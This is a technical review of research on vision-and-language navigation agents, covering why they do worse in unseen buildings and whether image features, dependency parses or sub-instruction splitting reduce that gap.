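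The first was ResNet's own classification of the view, a list of probabilities for 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second used an object detector to measure the total area of each of 152 kinds of object, weighted by the detector's confidence. The third, true segmentation, used human labels in Matterport3D to give the share of the view covered by each of 42 classes, such as floor, door or stairs. The fourth, learned segmentation, used a small network to estimate those 42 shares from the ResNet features. The researchers trained this network on 51 of the training buildings and tuned it on the other 10, so it needed no labels from the test buildings.

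| Image features | Room-to-Room, seen (%) | Room-to-Room, unseen (%) | Room-for-Room, seen (%) | Room-for-Room, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet features | 56.1 | 47.5 | 54.6 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet labels | 47.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Detected objects | 55.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 32.0 |
| True segmentation | 55.6 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 35.9 |
| Learned segmentation | 52.6 | 53.3 | 38.0 | 34.3 |

On Room-to-Room, three of the four replacements removed the gap, but in different ways. With ImageNet labels, success fell by 9.0 points in seen buildings and rose by 0.7 in unseen ones, so the gap closed mainly because the agent got worse in familiar buildings. On Room-for-Room, the same labels closed a 23.9-point gap but made the agent worse in both seen and unseen buildings. This shows that the advantage in seen buildings depended on visual detail, but closing the gap this way would not help a user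 in a new house.

Learned segmentation also lowered success in seen buildings by 3.5 points but raised it by 5.8 in unseen ones. True segmentation is the clearest case: it lowered success by only 0.5 points in seen buildings and raised it by 8.7 in unseen ones. It isn't practical, because a robot in a new house has no human labels for what it sees, but it shows how much the agent could gain from recognising things reliably. Zhang and colleagues also gave learned segmentation to two older agents. In unseen buildings, the self-monitoring agent improved from 38.0% to 40.6% and the regretful agent from 42.7% to 47.3%, but both lost almost 9 points in seen ones.

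Less information can produce a better agent. The ImageNet probabilities are a fixed function of the ResNet features, so they add no information, but they change which associations are easy to learn. In the earlier staircase example, the agent linked "stairs" to dark wood. If the agent receives only the share of the view covered by stairs, wooden and stone staircases of the same size look identical to it. It can't learn the link to dark wood, but it can link "stairs" to the stairs class, and that link still works in the next house.

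Coarser features also make it harder to recognise a particular hallway, so they would narrow a gap that came from memorised routes. They leave the agent with fewer weights to fit, which can reduce overfitting of any kind. A useful control would compress the ResNet features to 42 numbers at random. If that helped as much as segmentation, the improvement would not depend on the classes themselves. Learned segmentation also benefits from a network trained on human labels that the baseline never received.

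Detailed features can also work better in new buildings. *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* (2021) replaced the ResNet features of the EnvDrop agent with those of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. Like ResNet features, CLIP features describe a view with a long list of numbers rather than a fixed set of classes. Success in unseen buildings rose from 48.2% to between 52.5% and 54.7%, depending on the version of CLIP. A plausible reason is that captions use the same word for wooden and stone staircases, so CLIP learns to represent them similarly. The comparison gives no results for seen buildings, so it is unclear whether the gap between seen and unseen buildings also narrowed.

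### Why the visual explanation does not rule out word-level overfitting

Zhang and colleagues attributed the gap to low-level visual appearance rather than language. They have good evidence that the wording of instructions is not the cause. But overlap scores only compare sentences with each other, so they don't measure word-level overfitting, which concerns the link between a word and what the agent sees.

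Suppose an instruction in a new house reads "walk down the stairs", and the same sentence occurs in training, so its overlap with the training instructions is perfect. If the agent has tied "stairs" to the dark wooden stairs of its training houses, it will still fail at the new house's stone staircase, although the same sentence leads it to the right place in a seen building. This matches what Zhang and colleagues observed, a lower success rate in new buildings at equal overlap.

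The same fault would explain their other results. An agent without images has no such link, so it should have no gap. Success should fall as rooms look less like those on the training paths, and features that give all staircases the same label should help in new buildings. The visual explanation is therefore compatible with the second meaning of word-level overfitting, a link between a word and one building's objects, and the two may even describe the same fault.

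*Instruction-as-State* (2026) describes the problem similarly. Its agent first selects the clause to follow and then the relevant words within it. According to the paper's error analysis, visual features may align less reliably with words in unseen buildings, and new layouts can disrupt the earlier choice of clause. This analysis is based on inspecting individual failures. In the one shown, the agent follows the route correctly until the last step, where it picks the wrong doorway.

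A direct test would change the material of the stairs in a training building while keeping the floor plan and instructions the same. If the agent then missed the stairs, neither the layout nor the wording could explain the failure. *EnvEdit* (2022) instead made such changes to the training data, altering the style of the buildings, the appearance of objects and sometimes the objects themselves. Agents trained on the edited buildings did better on Room-to-Room and on Room-across-Room, a larger multilingual dataset. This fits the idea that agents otherwise tie words to particular appearances, though varied pictures could also help by making places harder to memorise.

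### The same question in Manhattan

Outdoors, the navigation graph contributes more to the drop. Zhang and colleagues had already divided the Touchdown streets by latitude and found that their agent completed 17.5% of routes in the training area and 5.3% in the other. Schumann and Riezler (2022) studied the drop in more detail in *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas*. They drew a boundary across lower Manhattan, discarded routes that crossed it, and trained on one side and tested on the other. They ran each experiment ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

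Their agent has two inputs that describe the graph. The junction type is the number of streets that leave the current viewpoint (two, three, four or more). The heading delta is the change in the agent's direction since the previous step. The agent needs it because the simulator automatically turns the agent to face the nearest street after each move. At a three-way junction, the simulator may already have turned the agent right. If the instruction is to turn right there, an agent without the heading delta will turn again and take the wrong street.

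The table gives task completion, the usual name for success rate on these datasets. Each column uses the image features that worked best there.

| Agent | Touchdown, seen (%) | Touchdown, unseen (%) | Map2Seq, seen (%) | Map2Seq, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.1 | 14.9 | 46.7 | 30.3 |
| Without heading delta | 29.3 | 14.8 | 44.9 | 23.6 |
| Without junction type | 25.5 | 4.3 | 47.5 | 7.1 |

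On Touchdown, the full agent's ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points in each area, so random variation between training runs does not explain the 14.2-point gap. But all ten runs used the same unseen area, and another part of the city might have given a different gap.

Without the junction type, the agent lost 3.6 points on familiar Touchdown streets and 10.6 on new ones, where it completed only 4.3% of routes. On Map2Seq, its success rate did not fall in the seen area but fell by more than three quarters in the unseen one. As in the staircase example, the word itself is familiar, but the agent could evidently recognise an intersection from the images only on streets it had seen before. It may also have memorised where the intersections on its training streets are.

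The junction type makes up for the failure only because the environment is a graph. A robot on a real pavement is not told how many streets leave its position, so the 14.9% overstates what the agent could do with its camera alone. Images contributed little in the new area. On Map2Seq, an agent without them completed 30.5% of unseen routes, about the same as the full agent. On Touchdown, it completed 9.5%, which is 5.4 points below the full agent.

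To explain the difference, Schumann and Riezler divided a Touchdown route into three sub-tasks: facing the right way at the start, choosing directions at intersections, and stopping. They supplied the correct actions for two and measured success on the third.

| Image features | Starting direction, seen / unseen (%) | Intersections, seen / unseen (%) | Stopping, seen / unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
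| High-level ResNet features | 77.5 / 67.6 | 85.5 / 45.7 | 41.0 / 36.1 |
| Low-level ResNet features | 91.5 / 84.1 | 81.1 / 52.4 | 40.2 / 35.2 |
| No images | 57.0 / 60.5 | 73.3 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 34.0 |

Images help the agent find its starting direction in Touchdown, where its initial heading is random. In Map2Seq, the agent starts out facing the right way. At intersections, images help on familiar streets but hurt on new ones. High-level features gave the best results at intersections in the seen area and the worst in the unseen area, a drop of almost 40 points. Low-level features did better than high-level ones on new streets, which complicates the idea that low-level appearance always causes the drop. The difference may depend on the task, since facing the right way can require only matching a few colours and shapes.

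Success at intersections fell by 15.4 points between the two areas even without images, so appearance can't explain this drop. Zhang and colleagues found no comparable drop in their indoor experiment. When Schumann and Riezler trained on both datasets together, the agent without images completed 42.1% of seen Map2Seq routes and 33.2% of unseen ones, a gap of 8.9 points. With high-level image features the gap was 20.7 points, so the images account for more than half of it, but not all.

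The unseen area may have a harder street plan, or the agent may have learned sequences of junctions that are common only in the training area. Another possible cause is word-level overfitting to the instructions. Map2Seq instructions often name shops, and if a name occurs at only one corner, even an agent without images could learn from it which way the training routes turn there. Researchers could test this by masking the shop names and seeing whether the gap narrows.

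Schumann and Riezler masked either object words or direction words in both training and testing on Touchdown, where instructions tend to describe how a shop looks rather than name it. Task completion hardly changed when object words were masked. It fell significantly when the agent had no direction words, but the agent still did fairly well. *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* had masked direction words only at test time, which cut one outdoor agent's success by 90%. The results probably differ because an agent trained on masked instructions learns to infer the missing turns from the surrounding words.

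These results suggest that the agent follows Touchdown instructions largely as a list of turns at successive junctions, which it can detect from the graph. The losses were similar in both areas, but the agent uses object words so little that this cannot show whether it has linked them to particular objects. Indoors, where *Which way is 'right'?* found agents that rely almost entirely on nouns, such links could reduce performance in new buildings much more.

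### Recent agents depend on both inputs

Recent studies have tested how changes to the visual input and to the language input each affect agents built on pretrained vision-language models. Most used only unseen environments, so their results do not show how much of the seen-unseen gap comes from vision and how much from language.

Low-level appearance can still make such a model fail. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) tested NaVid, a navigation agent built on a video-language model, in a laboratory reconstructed with 3D Gaussian splatting, which renders a scene from many small blobs. NaVid kept turning on the spot and succeeded in only 5.81% of episodes. The paper suggests the cause may be rendering noise that people do not notice. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, added motion blur to the images given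 to another agent, StreamVLN, and its success rate fell from 57.0% to 35.3%. When the camera swung from side to side, the rate fell to 20.1%.

Wang and colleagues also scored how clearly the instructions specify the route, with higher scores for clearer ones. Scores averaged 51.7 in failed episodes and 77.3 in successful ones. Vague directions may therefore cause failures independently of overfitting, though longer or more complicated routes could be both harder to describe and harder to follow. Vagueness could still widen the gap between familiar and new buildings, because an agent in a familiar building can fall back on the usual route.

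In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) changed images and instructions in the same unseen buildings. NaVid kept an average of 62% of its normal success rate under image faults such as blur, poor lighting and lens flare, and 64% under instruction changes such as a new style, masked words or misleading additions. These figures depend on how severe the researchers made each change, so their closeness does not show that vision and language matter equally. They do show that the wording of instructions can matter a great deal when it departs from the style of the training data, even though it explained almost none of the gap on Room-to-Room.

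*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of the image and instruction most affect the actions of four current agents. At 200 decision points, Makowski and colleagues marked the parts of the image that a person would consider important for the next move, then blurred different regions to measure their influence. Between 48% and 66% of the most influential 1% of pixels lay inside the marked areas. When they deleted words instead, the most influential word was in the relevant part of the instruction in 34% to 51% of cases. They suggest overfitting, too little variety in the training data or shortcuts as possible reasons why the agents rely on irrelevant input. However, some of the influential words outside the relevant part were repeated mentions of a relevant landmark, so relying on them was not necessarily a mistake.

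## Does a dependency parse of the instruction help in new buildings?

Adding a dependency parse made one Room-to-Room agent succeed somewhat more often in new buildings. It helped about as much in familiar buildings, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Li and colleagues tested this in the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "word-level shallow overfitting". They gave EnvDrop, an agent built by Tan and colleagues, a language encoder that follows the parse.

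### From a sentence to a tree

One of their examples begins "Walk forward then turn right at the stairs". In a typical dependency parse of this sentence, each word stands below its head, the word it depends on:

```
walk
├─ forward
└─ turn
   ├─ then
   ├─ right
   └─ stairs
      ├─ at
      └─ the
```

The parse puts all the words that specify the turn's direction and place below "turn". It also distinguishes between sentences that contain the same words. In "turn right at the piano and walk past the stairs", "piano" is below "turn" and "stairs" is below "walk". Swapping the two nouns in the sentence also swaps them in the tree.

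Li and colleagues used Stanford CoreNLP to parse English and Stanza to parse Hindi and Telugu. Before the agent uses the tree, the baseline's bidirectional LSTM processes the words in order and gives each word $j$ its vector $u_j$. This step matters because the tree network sums the words below a node, ignoring their order. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, give "cats climb trees" and "trees climb cats" as sentences that a model should tell apart. In both, "cats" and "trees" depend on "climb", so with plain word embeddings as input, the tree network would compute the same vector for "climb".

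### How the tree network combines words

The network is a Child-Sum Tree-LSTM, which Tai and colleagues recommend for trees in which a word can have any number of dependents. An ordinary LSTM updates its memory from the previous word. A Tree-LSTM updates it from all the words directly below the current one, its children, and works from the bottom of the tree to the top. For a word $j$ with children $C(j)$, it computes

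$$\bar u_j=\sum_{k\in C(j)}\hat u_k,\qquad f_{jk}=\sigma(A_f u_j+B_f\hat u_k+b_f)$$

$$i_j=\sigma(A_i u_j+B_i\bar u_j+b_i),\quad o_j=\sigma(A_o u_j+B_o\bar u_j+b_o),\quad z_j=\tanh(A_z u_j+B_z\bar u_j+b_z)$$

$$c_j=i_j\odot z_j+\sum_{k\in C(j)}f_{jk}\odot c_k,\qquad \hat u_j=o_j\odot\tanh(c_j)$$

The $A$, $B$ and $b$ are learned weights, $\sigma$ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The candidate $z_j$ is new content for the memory $c_j$, and the input gate $i_j$ sets how much of it to write. Each child $k$ has its own forget gate $f_{jk}$, which sets how much of that child's memory to keep, so the network can keep "right" and drop "then". The output gate $o_j$ sets how much of the resulting memory appears in the node's vector $\hat u_j$.

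The node "turn" is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that every vector has a single entry and that $u_{\text{turn}}=1$. Let all the $A$ and $B$ be 1 and all the $b$ be 0, except that $B_f=10$ and $b_f=-5$. The child "right" has the vector 0.5 and the memory 0.8, "stairs" has 0.3 and 0.4, and "then" has 0 for both. The children's vectors add up to 0.8, so the input and output gates are both $\sigma(1.8)\approx0.86$ and the candidate is $\tanh(1.8)\approx0.95$. The forget gate is $\sigma(1+5-5)\approx0.73$ for "right" and $\sigma(1+3-5)\approx0.27$ for "stairs". Then

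$$c_{\text{turn}}\approx0.86\times0.95+0.73\times0.8+0.27\times0.4\approx1.5,\qquad \hat u_{\text{turn}}\approx0.86\times\tanh(1.5)\approx0.78$$

If the sentence has "left" instead, with the vector −0.5 and the memory −0.8, the same calculation gives "turn" a vector of about 0.35. An agent that attends only to "turn" can therefore tell the two instructions apart.

The baseline could learn this distinction too, because its LSTM can carry information from "right" back to "turn". The tree mainly shortens the distance between related words, so "stairs", which comes four words after "turn" in the sentence, is only one link away in the tree.

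### Attention over the nodes

The decoder uses the same attention formula as the baseline, but with the node vectors $\hat u_j$ in place of the word vectors $u_j$. Each word still has one vector, so the agent attends over as many vectors as the baseline does. But if nearly all the attention falls on "turn", the output now combines "turn", "right" and "stairs".

Information moves only up the tree. The node "right" has no children, so it receives nothing from "turn" except what the first LSTM already carried over. The top node, "walk", can receive too much. Li and colleagues describe this node as grouping the phrase "walk forward", but in the parse above "turn" also depends on it. The vector for "walk" can then contain the whole sentence, including the later turn, unless the forget gate suppresses it. The tree therefore doesn't divide the instruction into separate steps, whereas sub-instruction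 methods do.

This also makes it harder to interpret the wine cellar example, in which only the agent with the parse shifted its attention along the instruction. A weight on a node can cover a whole phrase, which a weight on a word in the baseline may not, so the two sets of weights do not measure quite the same thing. The example is also a single route, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often attention fell on the right phrase across the validation set.

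### The success rates

Li and colleagues tested the agent on Room-to-Room and Room-across-Room. *Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the same buildings as Room-to-Room, with the same division into seen and unseen. Native speakers of English, Hindi and Telugu described the routes in their own words, so the instructions are not translations. The Room-across-Room routes average 14.9 metres, and 44.5% of them are not the shortest way to the goal.

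| Data | Agent | Seen (%) | Unseen (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room | Baseline | 58.3 | 45.3 | 13.0 |
| Room-to-Room | Baseline with an extra LSTM layer | 60.3 | 46.4 | 13.9 |
| Room-to-Room | With parse | 62.6 | 49.0 | 13.6 |
| Room-across-Room, English | Baseline | 48.1 | 38.5 | 9.6 |
| Room-across-Room, English | With parse | 48.1 | 39.2 | 8.9 |
| Room-across-Room, Hindi | Baseline | 49.6 | 39.9 | 9.7 |
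| Room-across-Room, Hindi | With parse | 55.2 | 42.5 | 12.7 |
| Room-across-Room, Telugu | Baseline | 45.8 | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| Room-across-Room, Telugu | With parse | 49.1 | 38.4 | 10.7 |

The baseline is EnvDrop without back-translation, a step in which a trained model writes instructions for extra training routes. Leaving out that step probably explains why the baseline scores 45.3%, lower than the 52.2% published for the full agent.

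On Room-to-Room, adding the parse raised success in unseen buildings by 3.7 points over the baseline. The extra LSTM layer alone accounts for 1.1 of these points, which leaves 2.6 for the parse itself. On the test set, the agent with the parse reached 47.8% success, a smaller gain of 2.1 points.

In unseen Room-to-Room buildings, the agent's paths changed less than its success rate, with the path score nDTW rising only from 0.58 to 0.59. The clearest improvement in nDTW was on the Hindi instructions in Room-across-Room, where it rose from 0.49 to 0.54. This is more informative than a gain in success rate, because Room-across-Room includes many detours that an agent can skip and still reach the goal. In Telugu, the success rate in new buildings barely changed, but nDTW rose from 0.50 to 0.52.

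Li and colleagues also report that their agent's success rate on the Room-across-Room test set is almost 10 points higher than that of Ku and colleagues' agent. Little of that lead can come from syntax, because EnvDrop without a parse was already 8.5 to 12.4 points ahead of Ku and colleagues' best single-language agents in unseen validation buildings. Those agents succeeded in 26.1% of English, 29.6% of Hindi and 29.8% of Telugu episodes.

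### Did the parse reduce overfitting?

In three of four comparisons, the agent's gain over the baseline was larger in seen buildings than in unseen ones, although Li and colleagues write in their abstract that it outperforms the baseline "especially in the unseen environment". The gains in seen and unseen buildings were 4.3 and 3.7 points on Room-to-Room, 5.6 and 2.6 in Hindi, and 3.3 and 0.1 in Telugu. The gap between seen and unseen buildings therefore widened in these three cases and narrowed only in English, by 0.7 points. Relative to the agent with an extra LSTM layer, the Room-to-Room gap narrowed by 0.3 points, which is far too small a change to be meaningful.

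The ratio of unseen to seen success shows a similar pattern. It stayed at about 0.78 on Room-to-Room and rose from 0.80 to 0.81 in English, but fell from 0.80 to 0.77 in Hindi and from 0.84 to 0.78 in Telugu.

However, the validation-seen instructions are also new to the agent, so an agent that handles new sentences better should improve in both seen and unseen buildings. Habits such as turning left at every mention of a piano lower the success rate in both, so removing them won't necessarily narrow the gap between the two.

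It would then be more relevant to compare training episodes with validation-seen episodes. If the parse reduced overfitting to the training sentences, success on training episodes should stay level or fall while success on validation-seen episodes rises. Li and colleagues do not report success on the training data, so their results cannot show whether this happened. An encoder that was simply better at the task would also score higher in both seen and unseen buildings.

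The results count against the idea that the parse breaks links between words and the objects of particular buildings, because breaking those links should have narrowed the gap between seen and unseen buildings. A later change to the agent's visual features narrowed this gap more. *CLEAR* (Li, Tan and Bansal, 2022) trained visual features to be similar for views from different buildings that contain the same objects. On Room-across-Room, its agent succeeded in 38.4% of seen and 35.1% of unseen episodes without this training, and in 34.1% and 35.6% with it. The agent's advantage in seen buildings disappeared, mostly because it got worse there.

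### Does parser quality explain the differences between languages?

Li and colleagues suggest that the gains may vary with the quality of each language's parser, and later write that Hindi and English benefited most because they have the best available parsers. That explanation fits the results for Hindi, which gained 2.6 points in new buildings, and Telugu, which gained 0.1, but not for English, which gained only 0.7 points on Room-across-Room despite gaining 3.7 on Room-to-Room.

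The two sets of English instructions are different, however. People typed the Room-to-Room instructions, which average 29 words. For Room-across-Room, they spoke while moving through the building and then transcribed their own recordings. The English transcripts average 101 words, and one published example describes a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom in a single sentence, with only commas between the steps. Parsers are likely to make more mistakes on such text, and even a correct tree would put the whole route under one root. But length alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The Telugu instructions are the shortest, averaging 56 words, and gained least, while Hindi, averaging 76, gained most.

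Li and colleagues do not report how accurate the parsers were on navigation instructions. In *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that Stanza attached 84.2% of words in English newspaper text to the correct head. At that accuracy, a Room-to-Room instruction of average length would contain four or five wrong links, and an English Room-across-Room instruction about 16. A wrong link can matter a great deal. For example, if the parser attaches "right" to "stairs", the node "turn" no longer receives information directly from "right".

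Researchers could test the explanation by correcting a few hundred parses by hand and seeing whether the same agent then does better. *Recursive Visual Imagination and Adaptive Linguistic Grounding for Vision Language Navigation* (2025) comes closest to this test. It compared ways of parsing the instructions for an agent on the continuous version of Room-to-Room. The agent navigated better with parses from GPT-4 than with parses from off-the-shelf tools whose output nobody had checked. This supports the idea that parser quality matters, at least in English.

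### Is it the syntax or the larger network?

The agent with the parse has about 8 million parameters and the baseline about 6 million. The new Tree-LSTM accounts for this difference almost exactly, since its vectors have 512 entries and each of its four components (three gates and the candidate) needs two 512 × 512 weight matrices, or about 2.1 million weights in total. Li and colleagues use the agent with the extra LSTM layer to rule out size alone as the explanation for the gain, but they do not give its parameter count. If the extra layer is bidirectional with 256 units in each direction, like the first, it adds only about 1.6 million weights, so the control may be slightly too small.

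Tai and colleagues were more careful about this when they tested the Tree-LSTM on ordinary text. They sized the networks to have nearly the same number of parameters and averaged the results of five training runs. The dependency tree helped in judging how similar two sentences are, where the tree network's scores had a correlation of 0.868 with human ratings, compared with 0.857 for a bidirectional LSTM. It did not help in classifying the sentiment of film reviews into five classes, where the tree network's accuracy was 48.4% and the bidirectional LSTM's was 49.1%. This may be because the tree network had fewer labelled phrases to learn from in the sentiment task.

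Li and colleagues report a single score for each agent, with no repeated runs. In the street-navigation experiments described earlier, success varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If runs varied as much here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the 2.6-point lead over the extra LSTM layer would be only 1.5 times that. This estimate leaves out the uncertainty from having just 11 unseen buildings. The parse raised unseen success in all four comparisons, which is some reassurance, but all four use the same buildings.

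Li and colleagues also tried two other ways of using syntax. Averaging the vectors in the dependency tree, instead of using a Tree-LSTM, lowered success in new buildings by around 3 points, to about 46%. That is no better than the extra LSTM layer, so the tree is of little use without a network that can select what to keep. Replacing the dependency tree with a constituency tree, which groups words into nested phrases such as "at the stairs" and "turn right at the stairs", lowered success by around 2 points, to about 47%. They conclude that dependency trees suit navigation better, but a 2-point difference between single runs is weak evidence for that.

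The most important missing control is a tree built without syntax. In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) replaced parse trees with trivial ones, such as a balanced tree made by repeatedly splitting the sentence in half. On ten language tasks, averaged over five runs, the trivial trees did as well as the parse trees or better. With a bidirectional LSTM below the tree, as in the navigation agent, the parse tree scored 68.6% at classifying how two nouns in a sentence are related, and the balanced tree scored 69.6%. In English-to-Chinese translation, the parse tree scored 22.2 BLEU, and a tree that only branches to the right scored 23.1.

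These results may not carry over to navigation. Shi and colleagues used constituency trees, and their models had to compress each sentence into one vector, whereas the navigation agent can attend to any node. In contrast to Shi and colleagues' results, *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that language models trained with trivial trees were worse at predicting text, and much worse on tests of grammar, than one trained with real parses. Comparing Li and colleagues' agent with an otherwise identical one given randomly rearranged trees would show which finding applies to navigation.

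### A direct test of sentence structure

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the agent of Li and colleagues relies less on single words than its baseline does. Such a test would give both agents instructions that combine familiar words in new ways, in familiar buildings. If the baseline follows "turn right at the piano" and "walk past the stairs" but fails when the nouns are swapped, while the agent with the parse succeeds, the parse has helped with structure. Researchers would need to choose places where both versions describe a possible route. *Navigating the Nuances* (2024) provides a grammar that breaks navigation instructions down into actions, landmarks, regions and directions, which researchers could recombine systematically.

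*Syntax-Guided Transformers* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2023) did test familiar words in combinations that never occurred in training, but in a much simpler environment. The agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid and receives commands such as "pull the small blue object that is inside of the small green box". The model used the parse as a mask, so that each word could attend only to words linked to it in the tree. One set of test commands, for example, mentioned yellow squares, although the training commands had paired "yellow" and "square" only with other words.

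Averaged over three runs and seven test sets of new combinations, Kamali and Kordjamshidi's agent did about 3% better than the best earlier agent, which succeeded in 82.2% of cases. With dependency parses, it also did significantly better on commands with one more clause than any in training, but with constituency parses its success rate on those commands was 69.1%, compared with 76.3% for the earlier agent. Part of the overall gain may come from making all layers of the encoder share their weights, which Kamali and Kordjamshidi also did. They also chose the best version of each model using samples from the same kinds of new combination, which makes the test somewhat easier.

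This is better evidence than the navigation results that a dependency parse can help an agent combine familiar words. It doesn't show whether a parse helps in new buildings, because the agent receives the colour, shape and size of every object as numbers. A yellow square is the same in training and testing, so the agent never has to recognise a familiar kind of object that looks different, such as a staircase made of unfamiliar stone.

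### Does a parse still help a pretrained language encoder?

Li and colleagues' agent learned its word vectors from navigation instructions alone. Pretrained encoders such as BERT, a Transformer trained to guess missing words in a large body of text, already contain some information about syntax. *CLEAR*, by Li, Tan and Bansal, used the same EnvDrop navigator with a multilingual BERT and no parse. In unseen Room-to-Room buildings, this agent succeeded in 49.1% of episodes, compared with 49.0% for the agent with the parse, and both had an nDTW of 0.59. The two papers may differ in other details of training, but the result suggests that pretraining can help at least as much as the parse did. Neither paper combined the parse with BERT, so it is unclear whether the two gains add up.

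Sachan and colleagues combined BERT with dependency trees for language tasks that don't involve navigation, such as determining who did what to whom in a sentence. The table gives F1 scores for the version in which the tree network processes BERT's output. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Parse | Words attached correctly (%) | F1 |
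|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 |
| Stanza | 84.2 | 87.5 |
| Parser trained on the same kind of text | 92.7 | 87.4 |
| Human annotation | 100 | 90.1 |

A dependency parse helped in new buildings only when a person had produced it. Even an automatic parser that attached almost 93% of words correctly gave no improvement, perhaps because its errors led the model to ignore the tree. An agent in a real house would have to rely on an automatic parser.

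Sachan and colleagues also tested something close to the seen-unseen gap by training on newspaper articles and testing on other kinds of text, including fiction. BERT fell from 87.5 to 81.5, and BERT with human parses fell from 90.1 to 83.9. The parses raised both scores, but the relative drop was 6.9% with or without them. This is much the same pattern as on Room-to-Room, and parser errors cannot be the reason here because humans produced the parses.

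Other results are more favourable to syntax. *Syntax-BERT* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports consistent gains from using syntax trees with the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on several language-understanding datasets. The type of pretraining may also matter. *Seeing Syntax* (2024) found that text encoders trained like CLIP, by matching whole captions with pictures, fail to capture even basic features of a dependency tree, such as which noun is the subject. Encoders trained to guess missing words do better. An agent with a CLIP-style text encoder therefore has more to gain from a parser than one with BERT. *Causal Graphical Models for Vision-Language Compositional Understanding* (2024) describes several ways to use parse trees in vision-language models, including swapping words in a caption and training the model to correct the change.

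Navigation researchers have largely moved on without settling the question. *CLEAR* cites the 2021 result only in a list of agents with specially designed attention, and *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (2024) lists it in its references. The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation Today and Tomorrow* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which Li and Bansal co-wrote, concentrates on pretrained models and covers LSTM-based agents only briefly. No one seems to have published a replication of the Room-to-Room result with repeated runs, or with a pretrained encoder feeding into the tree.

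## Which other kinds of linguistic structure have been tried?

A full dependency parse helped one agent about equally in seen and unseen buildings. Other researchers have either kept only the parts of sentence structure that seem useful for acting, such as where one step of a route ends and the next begins, or translated the instruction into logic. Some of these methods raise success in unseen buildings. But most studies don't report scores for seen buildings, and in those that report both, the gap between seen and unseen buildings stayed the same or widened relative to the closest baseline.

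### Splitting the instruction into steps

"Enter the doorway next to the bear head and wait there" describes two steps, and an agent needs only one of them at a time. Hong, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation*, split Room-to-Room instructions into steps, called sub-instructions, by applying hand-written rules to a dependency parse. The rules start a new sub-instruction at the main verb of each sentence, at a verb joined to it by a conjunction, and at a clause that follows without a conjunction. They also merge very short sub-instructions, such as "go straight", with a neighbouring one.

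The agent attends only to the current sub-instruction. At each step, a small extra network estimates the probability that the next move will complete that sub-instruction. If the probability is high enough, the agent goes on to the next one. It cannot skip a sub-instruction or go back. To train this network, Hong and colleagues paid annotators to mark which stretch of the route each sub-instruction describes. The resulting dataset, Fine-Grained Room-to-Room, averages 3.6 sub-instructions per instruction, each about seven words long.

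They added the method to four existing agents and tested them in unseen buildings.

| Agent | Success without (%) | Success with (%) | nDTW without | nDTW with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Room-to-Room agent | 21.8 | 22.9 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Speaker-Follower | 29.8 | 34.7 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Self-monitoring agent | 40.7 | 42.4 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| EnvDrop | 46.6 | 46.7 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The three agents trained by imitation alone improved and kept closer to the described route. EnvDrop, the strongest of the four, did not improve. Hong and colleagues suspect that learning when to move on interferes with EnvDrop's reinforcement learning, during which the agent can stray far from the route. They give no comparison in seen buildings, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

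The agents were also poor at detecting when a step was complete. EnvDrop moved on to the next step in only 21% of the cases where it should have. It moved on 1,559 times in 2,349 episodes, or about 0.7 times per episode, although an average instruction has 3.6 steps and so requires moving on 2.6 times. By these counts, it attended to fewer than two steps per episode on average but still reached the goal in 46.7% of episodes. Part of its success must therefore come from something other than following the steps in order.

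Splitting the sentence does not help the agent recognise what each part refers to. Hong and colleagues grouped similar sub-instructions and measured how far the self-monitoring agent was from the correct place when it moved on to the next one. The average distance was 2.2 metres for sub-instructions like "head down the stair" and 6.6 metres for those like "walk past the sink, fridge, oven".

### Motions, landmarks and spatial relations

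A finer analysis also labels the words within each step. *Towards Navigation by Reasoning over Spatial Configurations* (Zhang, Guo and Kordjamshidi, 2021) divides instructions into spatial configurations, the smallest units that describe where something is or how it moves relative to something else. In "move to the table with chair", "move" is the motion indicator, "to" is the spatial indicator and "table" is the landmark. *From Spatial Relations to Spatial Configurations* (2020) introduced the scheme for sentences with nested relations that earlier schemes could not represent.

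Their agent, SpC-NAV, adds the vectors for the motion and the main landmark to the vector for the whole configuration. Its attention starts on the first configuration and can only stay or move forward:

$$\alpha_{t,i}=\gamma_{t,0}\,\alpha_{t-1,i}+\gamma_{t,1}\,\alpha_{t-1,i-1}$$

Here $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on configuration $i$ at step $t$, and $\gamma_{t,0}$ and $\gamma_{t,1}$ are the shares of the weight that stay and move on. Suppose three configurations start with weights (1, 0, 0). If 70% moves on, the weights become (0.3, 0.7, 0). If 40% then moves on, they become (0.18, 0.54, 0.28). The agent computes these shares from its state, the current image, and the similarity between the landmark words and the names of objects that a detector finds in the image. Unlike the sub-instruction method, this method needs no human labels for when a step ends.

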